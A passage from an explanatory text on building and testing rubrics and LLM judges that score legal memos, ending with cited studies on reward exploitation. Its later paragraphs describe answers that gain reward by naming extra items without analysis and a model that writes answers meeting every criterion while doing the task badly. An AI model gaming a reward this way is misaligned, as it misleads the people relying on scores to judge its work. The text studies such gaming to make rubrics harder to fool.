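| Argues only improper means | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Leaves out the number of people with access | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Omits the laboratory, when the prompt has none | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The last three memos are sound and should lose no points. They matter as much as the flawed ones because a rubric can catch every flaw by rejecting nearly everything. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested checklists on correct and flawed reports. Six handwritten checks caught every flaw and passed 95.8 per cent of the correct reports. Twelve model-generated checks also caught every flaw but passed only 4.2 per cent of the correct reports. A rubric's author should therefore report both the share of flawed work it catches and the share of sound work it passes.

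One row has more than one fault, because a memo that fails A by never raising secrecy can't decide it correctly either. The author can isolate A by comparing that memo's score with the score of the memo that decides secrecy wrongly. The gap should be 0.10, the weight of A. Several of the other memos are inconsistent on purpose, since a memo that finds no secret would not normally find Corbel liable. A consistent memo would change two criteria at once, making it unclear which one the judge had noticed.

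The size of each drop can also reveal a problem with the judge. Suppose the judge gives B a score of 0.6 in the sound memo and 0.4 in the one that decides secrecy wrongly. It has ranked the memos correctly, but the revised score falls by only 0.10, from 0.79 to 0.69, instead of the 0.52 predicted in the table. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes this problem, in which criteria with equal weights have unequal effects because the judge separates good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. Changing the weight of B would hide the fault in this one rubric, so it would be better to start by giving the judge clearer examples of what does and doesn't satisfy B.

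The same edits can show what a reward encourages before anyone trains on it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* altered the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward. Under the flat sum, naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing changed it by about one point. The corresponding edits for Harrow's rubric would be naming three legal doctrines without applying them and deleting the sentence about the customer's promise.

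Memos edited in this way test only the criteria that the rubric already has. To look for missing criteria, *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write answers that meet every criterion but still do the task badly, and another to repair the rubric until it catches them. The resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent when the model wrote answers without trying to defeat the rubric and 70.1 per cent for rubrics written directly from the question. A memo on Harrow's claim could satisfy all five criteria and every added rule but still tell a client in California that it has ten years to sue, when the limit there is three.
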